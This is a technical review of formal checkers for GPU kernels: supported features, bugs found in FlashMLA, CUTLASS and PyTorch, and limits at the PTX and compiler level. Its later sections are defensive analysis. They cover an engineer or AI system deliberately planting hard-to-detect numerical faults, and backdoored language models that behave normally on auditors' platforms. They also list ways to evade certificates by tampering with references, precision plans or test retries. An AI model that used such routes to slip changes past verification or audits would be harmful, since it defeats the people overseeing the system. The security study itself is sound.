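Volta, SentryWard, Dirigo and LARK each check one set of tensor shapes at a time. A server that batches users' requests constantly receives inputs with new shapes, so its developers would have to check every shape or pad the inputs to a few standard sizes. SentryWard makes these checks practical by describing repeated work once, with an index, instead of writing it out for every entry. Making the output of a matrix multiplication or softmax eight times as wide therefore changed SentryWard's checking time by less than 10%. Longer sums take longer to check, roughly in proportion to their length for a matrix multiplication.

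None of the four accepts a branch or a loop length that depends on the contents of a tensor. All 17 configurations that SentryWard could not handle had control flow of this kind.

Some kernels use memory addresses that depend on data. In paged attention, a server stores the keys and values of a conversation in pages scattered across memory, and the kernel looks up each page's location in a table. Volta, Dirigo and LARK don't support such lookups. SentryWard does if the user states enough about the table. For example, two threads writing to pages listed in the table could race if their entries were the same. The user can state that all entries differ, and an SMT solver then checks whether the writes can overlap. The proof applies only if the table has no duplicates when the kernel runs.

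Kernels for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks (experts), are even harder to check. The routing kernel has to find the highest scores, so its control flow depends on the data. Driscoll and colleagues name this as a practical case outside Volta's scope. The matrix multiplication that follows also has data-dependent control flow if the number of tokens sent to an expert sets the length of a loop.

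Routing kernels also often use atomic updates, which Volta, its extended version and LARK all reject. This restriction doesn't look fundamental for real-number equivalence, because the order of additions doesn't matter in exact arithmetic. A checker could treat the threads' contributions as a single sum, as long as no thread reads the total before the others finish.

### Tensor cores, square roots and number formats

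Volta and LARK support the older tensor-core instructions, which make the threads of a warp wait for one another. SentryWard and the extended Volta of Costa and colleagues also support Blackwell's tensor-core instructions, which run in the background and keep their totals in a separate tensor memory that the kernel must allocate and free. 121 of SentryWard's 189 configurations use the Blackwell instructions.

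A kernel can remain unproved even when its instructions are supported. No language model completed LARK's proof for batched matrix multiplication in PTX or CUDA. Each block of that kernel has four warps, and the proof has to follow a warp through 16 rounds of tensor-core operations and then combine the warps' results. GLM 5.3 did verify the AMD version, which uses one group of 64 threads per block and so has no results to combine across warps.

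Square roots are no longer a serious obstacle, since the extended Volta, LARK and the method of Browne and colleagues have all verified normalization kernels, which compute square roots.

Number formats restrict LARK more. Zhang, Nie and colleagues list bf16, 8-bit types, integer wraparound and most bit operations among the features it rejects. This excludes many compressed-model kernels, which unpack several small weights from one integer. Dirigo represents integers as fixed-width strings of bits, so it can model such operations exactly.

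### Asynchronous copies and warp specialization

Fast kernels for Hopper and Blackwell often use warp specialization, in which some warps fetch data while others start multiplications. A dedicated copying unit moves the data, and the tensor cores multiply in the background. The threads coordinate through barriers. Each barrier has two counters, one for the signals still expected and one for the amount of data still in transit, and opens when both reach zero.

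Suppose a warp needs a tile of A and a tile of B, each with 8,192 entries. The correct kernel sets the barrier's count to 16,384 and then starts both copies. Each copy subtracts 8,192 from the count when it finishes, so the barrier opens once both tiles have arrived.

A faulty version announces A's 8,192 entries, starts copying them, and only then announces B's. If A's copy finishes before B's announcement, both counters are at zero and the barrier opens. The tensor core may then multiply by a tile of B that hasn't arrived. If B's announcement comes before A's copy finishes, the result is correct, so a test may never expose the fault.

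SentryWard simulates the kernel once and records which updates opened each barrier. It then checks whether a different execution order could open a barrier too early. The number of possible orders is enormous, but SentryWard can answer this by solving a minimum-cut problem, a standard graph problem with fast algorithms. Wu and colleagues prove that, under their model, a kernel passes this check and three related ones exactly when every execution order assigns the same updates to each barrier opening.

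The next step checks for conflicting memory accesses that no barrier puts in order, and for memory that the kernel frees while an operation may still be using it. If it finds neither, every execution order gives the same result. SentryWard can then derive formulas for the outputs and compare them with the PyTorch reference.

It avoids writing out long sums. A reference might add A[t, k]·B[k, j] for k from 0 to 127, while the kernel uses k = 64i + k′, with i equal to 0 or 1 and k′ from 0 to 63. To show that both cover the same terms, SentryWard represents each set of indices as a polynomial in which the exponents are the indices:

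(1 + x⁶⁴)(1 + x + … + x⁶³) = 1 + x + … + x¹²⁷

Every coefficient on the right is 1, so the kernel includes each term exactly once. If it skipped or repeated a term, the polynomials would differ.

For the streaming softmax, SentryWard relies on proof patterns prepared in advance, so a correct kernel with a new kind of running update could fail the check.

### Several kernels and backward passes

Many optimized programs launch several kernels with PyTorch operations in between. Dirigo handles these programs directly because it records the whole program. With a tool that checks one kernel at a time, the user has to divide the reference into matching pieces, which fails if an optimization moves work from one kernel to another. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* points out that Volta has a further difficulty because one block of the last kernel often depends on many blocks of the kernel before it.

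Backward passes mostly use the same operations as forward passes, but fewer experiments include them. Volta checked a gradient kernel from Megatron-LM only for races. SentryWard found a race in PyTorch 2.8's backward pass for multi-margin loss. In that kernel, thread 0 writes the gradient for the correct class, and each thread then multiplies its own entries by a factor. No barrier separates the two steps, so another thread may scale the correct class's entry before thread 0 has written it. PyTorch's developers had independently fixed this in version 2.9 by adding a barrier.

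SentryWard also flagged three backward kernels from FlashAttention, in which all 32 threads of a warp initialize the same barrier. Other developers had reported that fault independently.

### Three kernels

Nearly every tool in the table can check an element-wise activation such as ReLU. The proofs are also strongest for these kernels, because the method of Browne and colleagues proves bit-for-bit equivalence.

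Checking FlashAttention-2 requires a real-number tool that supports loops and tensor cores. Its streaming softmax rules out the bitwise method, and its loop rules out Gimlet's checker. Volta has verified a handwritten kernel that uses the algorithm's techniques, for one attention head with 16 queries and 512 keys. LARK has verified a FlashAttention kernel in PTX, using 172.5 million Opus 5.5 input tokens.

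Checking a current production kernel can depend heavily on support for recent hardware. One example is a Blackwell kernel in FlashMLA, DeepSeek's attention library, which is used during text generation and attends only to selected earlier positions. Pairs of threads in different warps exchange the largest score in a row through a shared buffer. After the last block of keys, they reuse the buffer to exchange sums. The original code had no barrier before this reuse, so a fast thread could overwrite a maximum that its partner had not yet read.

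This kernel passed all 1,534 tests on a B200 GPU. When Wu and colleagues inserted a delay before the last read, 637 tests failed. With an added barrier, all of them passed despite the delay, and FlashMLA's developers adopted a fix. The original Volta and LARK don't support the Blackwell instructions that such kernels use. SentryWard verified seven of 12 FlashMLA configurations and flagged the other five.

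### Triton

A tool can check a Triton kernel before or after compilation. Gimlet's checker works at an early stage, before the compiler does much of its work. According to *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025), the compiler arranges memory accesses, allocates shared memory and synchronizes the threads. Triton programmers normally don't write barriers, so a check of the source can't find a missing one.

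SentryWard and Volta can instead check the PTX that Triton generates. If the reference is PyTorch, as in most of SentryWard's experiments, the proof doesn't depend on the Triton compiler being correct, because a compiler bug would show up in the PTX. SentryWard verified 11 of 13 configurations from Triton and flagged the other two. One of these was a matrix multiplication that disposes of a barrier before the last background operation has finished using it, a bug that Triton's developers confirmed.

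However, each PTX proof applies to only one compiled version. Developers usually let Triton try many block sizes and keep the fastest, and each block size produces different PTX. They would therefore run the check after tuning and again whenever they update the compiler.

When Costa and colleagues used Triton as the reference, Volta compared the language model's code with the PTX from Triton's compiler. A proof that the two are equivalent can't expose a mistake already in the Triton kernel.

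### From PTX to machine code

No PTX proof covers the last compilation step, from PTX to machine code. NVIDIA's compiler for this step is closed-source, and its output is undocumented. A translation validator could compare each compiled kernel with its PTX, but someone would first have to work out what every machine instruction does.

Code can be incorrect at one level and correct at the other, as in an example Blackwell kernel from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of templates for matrix multiplication and related kernels. Each thread starts loading its results from tensor memory and then, without waiting for the load to finish, signals that the kernel may free that memory. SentryWard reported this as an error. Wu and colleagues added the missing wait, but the generated code stayed the same because the compiler in CUDA 13.2 already inserts one.

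The original program therefore worked only because of a choice that PTX does not guarantee. None of these tools would detect the opposite case, in which the compiler turns correct PTX into faulty machine code.

Numerical tests on a GPU run the machine code, so they are worth keeping even after a proof. But they cover only the tested inputs and the current driver.

The proofs also use a simplified model of PTX. On a real GPU, a thread's write may become visible to other threads after a delay, and programmers use instructions called fences to control this. SentryWard assumes that every write is visible immediately and doesn't check fences, so it could accept a kernel that lacks a fence it needs.

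### Race checkers and Kuiper

Developers who can't get an equivalence proof may still be able to rule out races. *Contract-Based General-Purpose GPU Programming* (2014) describes how GPUVerify does this by instrumenting the program to record its reads and writes and proving that no two accesses conflict. GPUVerify also proves that there is no barrier divergence, in which some threads of a block reach a barrier and others don't.

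GPUVerify works without a reference, so it can't check whether a kernel computes the right function. But Dirigo's results show that races are common enough to make checking for them worthwhile.

FaialAA, a newer race checker, accepts kernels with unknown array indices and more complicated control flow, including some that Volta rejects. However, Driscoll and colleagues explain that it supports only block-wide barriers. It splits a kernel at these barriers and checks each interval separately. Tensor-core instructions can synchronize one warp while the others continue, so the warps no longer share the same intervals.

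Kuiper requires more work from the programmer, who writes the kernel and its proof together. *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026) describes it as close to CUDA and expressive enough to prove that a kernel gives correct results and has no races. Kuiper doesn't fully model barriers, so it can't rule out deadlocks. Its developers have used it for single operations from KernelBench.

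For an existing CUDA kernel, this means rewriting the code and verifying the final, fully optimized version, which is usually the hardest to reason about. The same work proposes OptiGPU, which applies rewrite steps to GPU programs and aims for similar guarantees with less proof effort.

### Use in practice

SentryWard's findings have led to fixes in CUTLASS, FlashMLA, FlashInfer and vLLM. Wu and colleagues list the bug reports and patches, but don't present them as evidence that any project runs the checker when reviewing new code. Taneja and colleagues at Gimlet Labs describe their own checker as early work.

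SentryWard is fast enough to run on every code change, but someone would have to examine its warnings, because not all of the 64 flagged configurations contain confirmed bugs. In 22 of them, SentryWard could not prove that an access finishes before the kernel frees the memory, but the access may never be late.

Developers might also adopt a checker to make kernels faster. Wu and colleagues removed barriers and waits one at a time from 95 kernels and kept each removal that SentryWard's synchronization and memory checks still accepted. They found acceptable removals in 83 kernels and eliminated 37.7% of the synchronization steps executed across all 95. The median gain in running time was only 1%, but the largest was 15%. Each removal is proved safe only for the configuration that SentryWard checked, so a barrier removed for one shape may be necessary at another.

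## Whether a deliberate numerical change can be made provably visible

Most faulty kernels are accidents, but an engineer or an AI system could deliberately write one with a fault that tests are unlikely to expose. One defense would be to accept a kernel change only with a certificate, a machine-checked proof that the new kernel is equivalent to its reference on every valid input. A harmful change would then either fail the check or lie outside what the certificate covers.

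This argument holds only if the kernel that runs is the one the checker examined, the checker is sound, and its model describes the GPU accurately. The certified property must also exclude harm, so the reference must be harmless and the chosen kind of equivalence must allow no harmful differences.

A LARK certificate applies to one exact kernel text, so an ordinary build system can ensure that the right kernel runs by refusing to ship any other. The evidence for soundness is fairly good, since LARK rejected all 42 of its mutants. But even a proof assistant can fail, as Lean did when it accepted a false Collatz proof in July 2026. It is less clear how much harm the certified property excludes, because that depends on how the proof treats rounding.

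### One kernel, five edits

Consider an RMSNorm kernel for rows of 4,096 fp16 numbers. It sums the squares of each row's entries in fp32 and divides by 4,096 to get the mean square, ms. Each output is w·x/√(ms + ε), with ε = 10^-6, and the kernel rounds it to fp16 only when storing it. Suppose all the weights w are 1 and someone proposes five edits.

One edit omits the square of any entry equal to exactly 100 from the mean. Inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution practically never contain that value, so a random test would pass. But in a row with one 100 and 4,095 ones, the computed mean square falls from 3.44 to 1, and the outputs for the ones rise from 0.54 to 1. Any attempt to prove equivalence on all inputs must fail, because the edited and original programs differ on this row. numoracle would flag this row but accept any row without a 100.

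Another edit misplaces ε and computes (1/√ms) + ε. On a row with a mean square of 1, this changes the result by about 1.5 parts in a million, which rounding to fp16 normally hides. A proof of equivalence over the real numbers still fails, because the two formulas define different functions. In Shi's experiments, numoracle missed this fault on ordinary rows but caught every instance on rows with a mean square close to ε.

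Keeping the running total in fp16 doesn't change the formula, so a real-number proof would still succeed. If every entry is 1 and the kernel adds the squares one at a time, the total stops at 2,048. The mean square is then 1/2, and every output is 1.414 instead of 1, which numoracle would flag. But if the kernel adds the squares in pairs, every partial total is a power of two that fp16 represents exactly. The output is then correct, so this row doesn't reveal the lower precision. Shi tested nine mutants with less precise totals, all in vLLM's Mamba2 kernels, and numoracle caught at least eight.

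A truncating store drops the extra digits of the output instead of rounding to the nearest fp16 number. For example, 1.0009 should round to 1.0009765625, but truncation gives 1. The error is at most the gap between neighboring fp16 numbers, or about 0.098% of the value. PyTorch's default relative tolerance for fp16 is 0.1%, so every truncated output passes its test if the reference is correctly rounded.

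numoracle's rounding-interval check is much better at finding this fault. Shi proves that it rejects each truncated entry with a probability of at least about one quarter. The proof assumes that the error before the store is at most an eighth of a step, as it should be here, and that exact results fall evenly between fp16 numbers. With 100 independent entries, a truncating kernel escapes with a probability of at most about one in a million.

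The last edit is a legitimate optimization that adds the squares in pairs, still in fp32. It passes both a real-number proof and numoracle. A bitwise proof fails unless the specification adds the squares in the same order, because on some rows the small difference in the total changes how an output rounds.

The table shows what each method would conclude and whether anyone has measured it.

| Edit | Real-number proof | Bitwise proof | Error-bound check (numoracle) |
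|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the square of 100 | rejects (inferred) | rejects (inferred) | flags only rows containing 100 (inferred) |
| Misplace ε | rejects (inferred) | rejects (inferred) | misses on ordinary rows, flags when ms is near ε (measured) |
| Keep the total in fp16 | accepts (inferred) | rejects (inferred) | flags rows where the loss is large (inferred; similar mutants measured in vLLM) |
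| Truncate the output | accepts (inferred) | rejects (inferred) | flags (measured: all 11 Liger mutants caught, two in vLLM missed) |
| Add in pairs | accepts (measured by Volta on plain sums) | rejects unless the specification uses that order (inferred) | accepts (measured) |

The bitwise column is the most speculative. Browne and colleagues verified softmax and three norms, but not RMSNorm, and their method covers only fp32, so the column depends on someone extending it to fp16. In the closest measured case, their method rejected the ReLU kernel that differed from its reference only at negative zero. LARK has verified several RMSNorm kernels, but its mutants were of ReLU, softmax and matrix multiplication.

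Combining a real-number proof with numoracle gives the right verdict on all five edits, provided the test inputs include rows that expose the fp16 total. But the combination could miss a kernel that uses the fp16 total only when a row contains some rare value. Both versions compute the same formula, so a real-number proof could succeed, and numoracle would detect the change only if a test row contained that value. Checkers that reject branches on tensor contents would block the simplest form of this. A bitwise proof or a proved error bound for every valid input would block every form, but no tool yet derives such bounds directly from GPU kernels.

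### What legal rounding can carry

Even an error-bound check with no gaps accepts any legal output, which leaves the author some freedom. In a single RMSNorm this freedom is small, because most entries have only one legal fp16 value. But a language model performs many such operations in sequence, and small differences in one carry into the next.

Three papers show that an attacker can use differences of this size. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can behave normally until an ordinary compiler processes it, and then behave as an attacker chose. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) shows that moving a model from one type of GPU to another can have the same effect, even in fp32. *FLOATDOOR* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model can behave as an attacker chose on one serving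 platform and normally on the platform where auditors test it.

In all three studies, the attackers altered the model and used unmodified compilers and hardware. The results show that a numerical difference can fall within any reasonable error bound and still matter, at least when an attacker has prepared the model for it. They don't show that someone who can change only a kernel could plant a chosen behavior in an unaltered model.

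Chen and colleagues considered compiler verification as a defense and concluded that existing techniques don't apply directly. Those techniques look for logical errors, but rounding differences are often unavoidable even in a correct compilation.

Retraining the model is another possible defense, with mixed results. In experiments by Möller and colleagues, a single training step on clean data left at most 6% of the backdoors working. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced their attack's success rate from about 100% to between 5% and 24%, still above the 1% to 10% for unaltered models.

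### Requiring exact bits

The obvious response is to certify that every kernel returns exactly the bits required by one fixed specification, including rounding. A kernel's author then can't choose among several permitted outputs. If all platforms follow the same specification, a model also can't behave differently on the auditor's machine.

One result from Möller and colleagues supports this reply. Their attack succeeded at least some of the time for every model and pair of GPUs they tried, except for one model on two configurations of the A100. Those two configurations returned identical bits for that model, so there was no numerical difference for the attack to exploit.

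A bitwise specification is stricter than determinism. A deterministic kernel returns the same bits whenever it runs on the same input, but it can still be faulty. A batch-invariant kernel also uses the same order of additions for every batch size. This matters for servers, which process many users' requests together, because with ordinary kernels the number of requests in a batch can change the order of additions and therefore the bits of each answer. Möller and colleagues saw this effect when they varied the batch size as a defense, which stopped some backdoors from working but left others unaffected.

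Neither property proves that a kernel is correct, but both make auditing easier. An auditor can rerun a sample of a server's work on a separate machine of the same type and compare the outputs bit for bit. With reproducible kernels, any mismatch needs an explanation, whereas with non-reproducible kernels the auditor has to allow a tolerance.

How much speed is lost depends on how widely the specification applies. The loss can be small on a single type of GPU. The Triton kernels in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* produce the same bits as cuBLAS and run about as fast as PyTorch's own Triton kernels. A specification can also prescribe a parallel order that suits the hardware, but this makes it longer and harder to review.

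A specification that covers several types of GPU would probably add more overhead, because their tensor cores add products differently. Kernels would have to avoid tensor cores or use them only where the results agree. Loose and colleagues tested a rough substitute by storing and computing everything in fp32. The share of prompts on which their attack worked on both platforms fell from 100% to below 1%, and scores on two standard benchmarks changed by less than a percentage point. They report a "significant runtime overhead" but give no figure. Fp32 is also not a reliable substitute for bit-identical results, since the attack by Möller and colleagues worked in that format.

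Requiring bit-exact results also doesn't remove misbehavior from an altered model. If the model misbehaves under the specified arithmetic, every certified kernel will reproduce the misbehavior, which lets auditors observe it on their own machines.

### What an attacker could change instead

Once a checker verifies the kernel against a reference, the reference becomes an attractive target for tampering. If someone misplaces ε in the reference, the checker will certify a kernel with the same mistake.

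The precision plan in numoracle is another target, since a one-word edit would change the format of the running total from fp32 to fp16. For rows of 128 entries, this would raise the permitted output error from about 0.05% to roughly 2%, and a kernel with a less precise total could pass. For rows of 4,096 entries, the edit would backfire because the permitted error would exceed the total itself, so numoracle could not rule out a negative mean square and would report the result as inconclusive.

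An attacker could also exploit the conditions attached to a certificate. A proof for rows of 4,096 entries doesn't cover other lengths, and code can behave differently for a particular shape, as GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel did. The serving system should therefore compare each call with the certified shapes and settings, and run the reference when they don't match.

Some conditions come from the kernel's author. Browne and colleagues told their models to state the weakest reasonable conditions for the safety proof, because needlessly strict ones weaken the guarantee, but nothing in their system enforces this. LARK avoids the problem by deriving its conditions from the task. Zhang, Nie and colleagues also proved that at least one input always satisfies these conditions, so a theorem can't be true merely because no input meets its assumptions.

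LARK's theorem covers only the declared output arrays, so it would still hold if a kernel computed RMSNorm correctly but also overwrote data elsewhere in memory. A memory-safety proof, such as the one Browne and colleagues require from VerCors, would rule this out if its annotations grant the kernel no more access than it needs.

Many kernels share the translator and the checker, so a change to either could have wide effects. In the system by Browne and colleagues, for instance, a translator that gave `expf` and the less accurate `__expf` the same symbol would let one replace the other unnoticed. An attacker could also look for a bug in the SMT solver, whose answers the system trusts. Browne and colleagues point to Lean-SMT, which reconstructs solver results as proofs that Lean can check, but they don't use it.

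No proof covers NVIDIA's closed compiler, which translates PTX into machine code. Ken Thompson explained the general problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler that inserts a back door whenever it compiles the login program, and that copies its malicious code into any new version of itself it compiles. An attacker can then delete that code from the compiler's source, and each new version will still contain it. Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutinizing source code protects a user who compiles it with untrusted tools.

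A proof about PTX has the same weakness, and so does a proof checker, because it is also a compiled program. If several checkers were written and built independently, though, an attacker would have to compromise more than one. Numerical tests run the final machine code, so they might expose a corrupted compiler, but not one that changes results only for rare inputs.

Attacking these components generally requires more access than kernel authors have. They usually can't replace NVIDIA's compiler or Lean, for example. Requiring a certificate would therefore leave them fewer ways to attack, as long as they can't also edit the reference, the plan or the build system.

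### What a reviewer has to read

The faulty matrix multiplication in LARK's example is about 300 lines of PTX with one missing barrier. Its reference is a single matrix product. Shi's reference for Liger's RMSNorm has six statements, with each operation's number format written next to it. A reviewer can check the position of ε in one of those statements and the format of the running total in another.

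References also change less often than kernels. Developers may rewrite an RMSNorm kernel for every generation of GPUs while its definition stays the same. Edits to the definition are rare enough that a second person can approve each one.

The benefit shrinks if the specification is long or if few people understand it. numoracle's reference for Mamba2 takes 145 lines with its helper functions, and the core library that interprets it has 1,535 lines. AI systems may also help write the specification. Shi used Claude and Codex for parts of numoracle's library and references, so reviewers can't assume the specification is independent of the kind of system that writes the kernels it is used to check.

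A mistake that makes a specification too strict is easier to notice than one that makes it too permissive. One of Shi's early plans was too strict because it treated a bf16 product as fp32. Correct kernels failed, and an audit found the error. A plan that is too permissive causes no false alarms, so nobody has an obvious reason to look for the mistake. Automatically comparing plans with the kernels' code would help, but Shi leaves that to future work.

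### Refusals and timeouts

A strict policy would block any kernel that lacks a certificate, whatever the reason it lacks one. This would exclude many legitimate kernels today. Even SentryWard left 84 of its 189 configurations unproved.

How much a reviewer learns from a failure depends on its cause. LARK can refuse a kernel before attempting a proof if the kernel contains an unsupported operation, such as an atomic update. A race report is more useful because it can identify two threads and the memory location they share, which a reviewer can check in the code. If a proof runs out of time or money, the reviewer learns almost nothing about the kernel. Zhang, Nie and colleagues therefore define a rejection as leaving open whether the kernel is correct.

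Explanations from language models don't reliably fill this gap. In experiments by Zhang, Nie and colleagues, the model that gave second opinions reviewed 20 verdicts that would each have ended a proof attempt, and disagreed with 11 of them.

The safest response is to keep using the previous certified kernel or the PyTorch reference, which is slower but introduces no new code. The slowdown can be large. When Costa and colleagues required a proof from the original Volta, their matrix multiplication lost more than three quarters of its speed. A team could make exceptions for important kernels after a manual review, but an attacker could then deliberately use an unsupported feature to avoid the proof. Exceptions therefore need stricter review than certified kernels, and the team should track how many it grants.

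Authors can safely retry a failed proof as often as they like, because a sound checker never accepts a false theorem. But numoracle is a test, so an author who can run it repeatedly on the same inputs can keep adjusting a faulty kernel until its outputs on those inputs are legal. The remedy, as with Mirage's random test, is to draw new inputs after each submission. For numoracle, these should include unusual inputs, such as rows with a mean square near ε.
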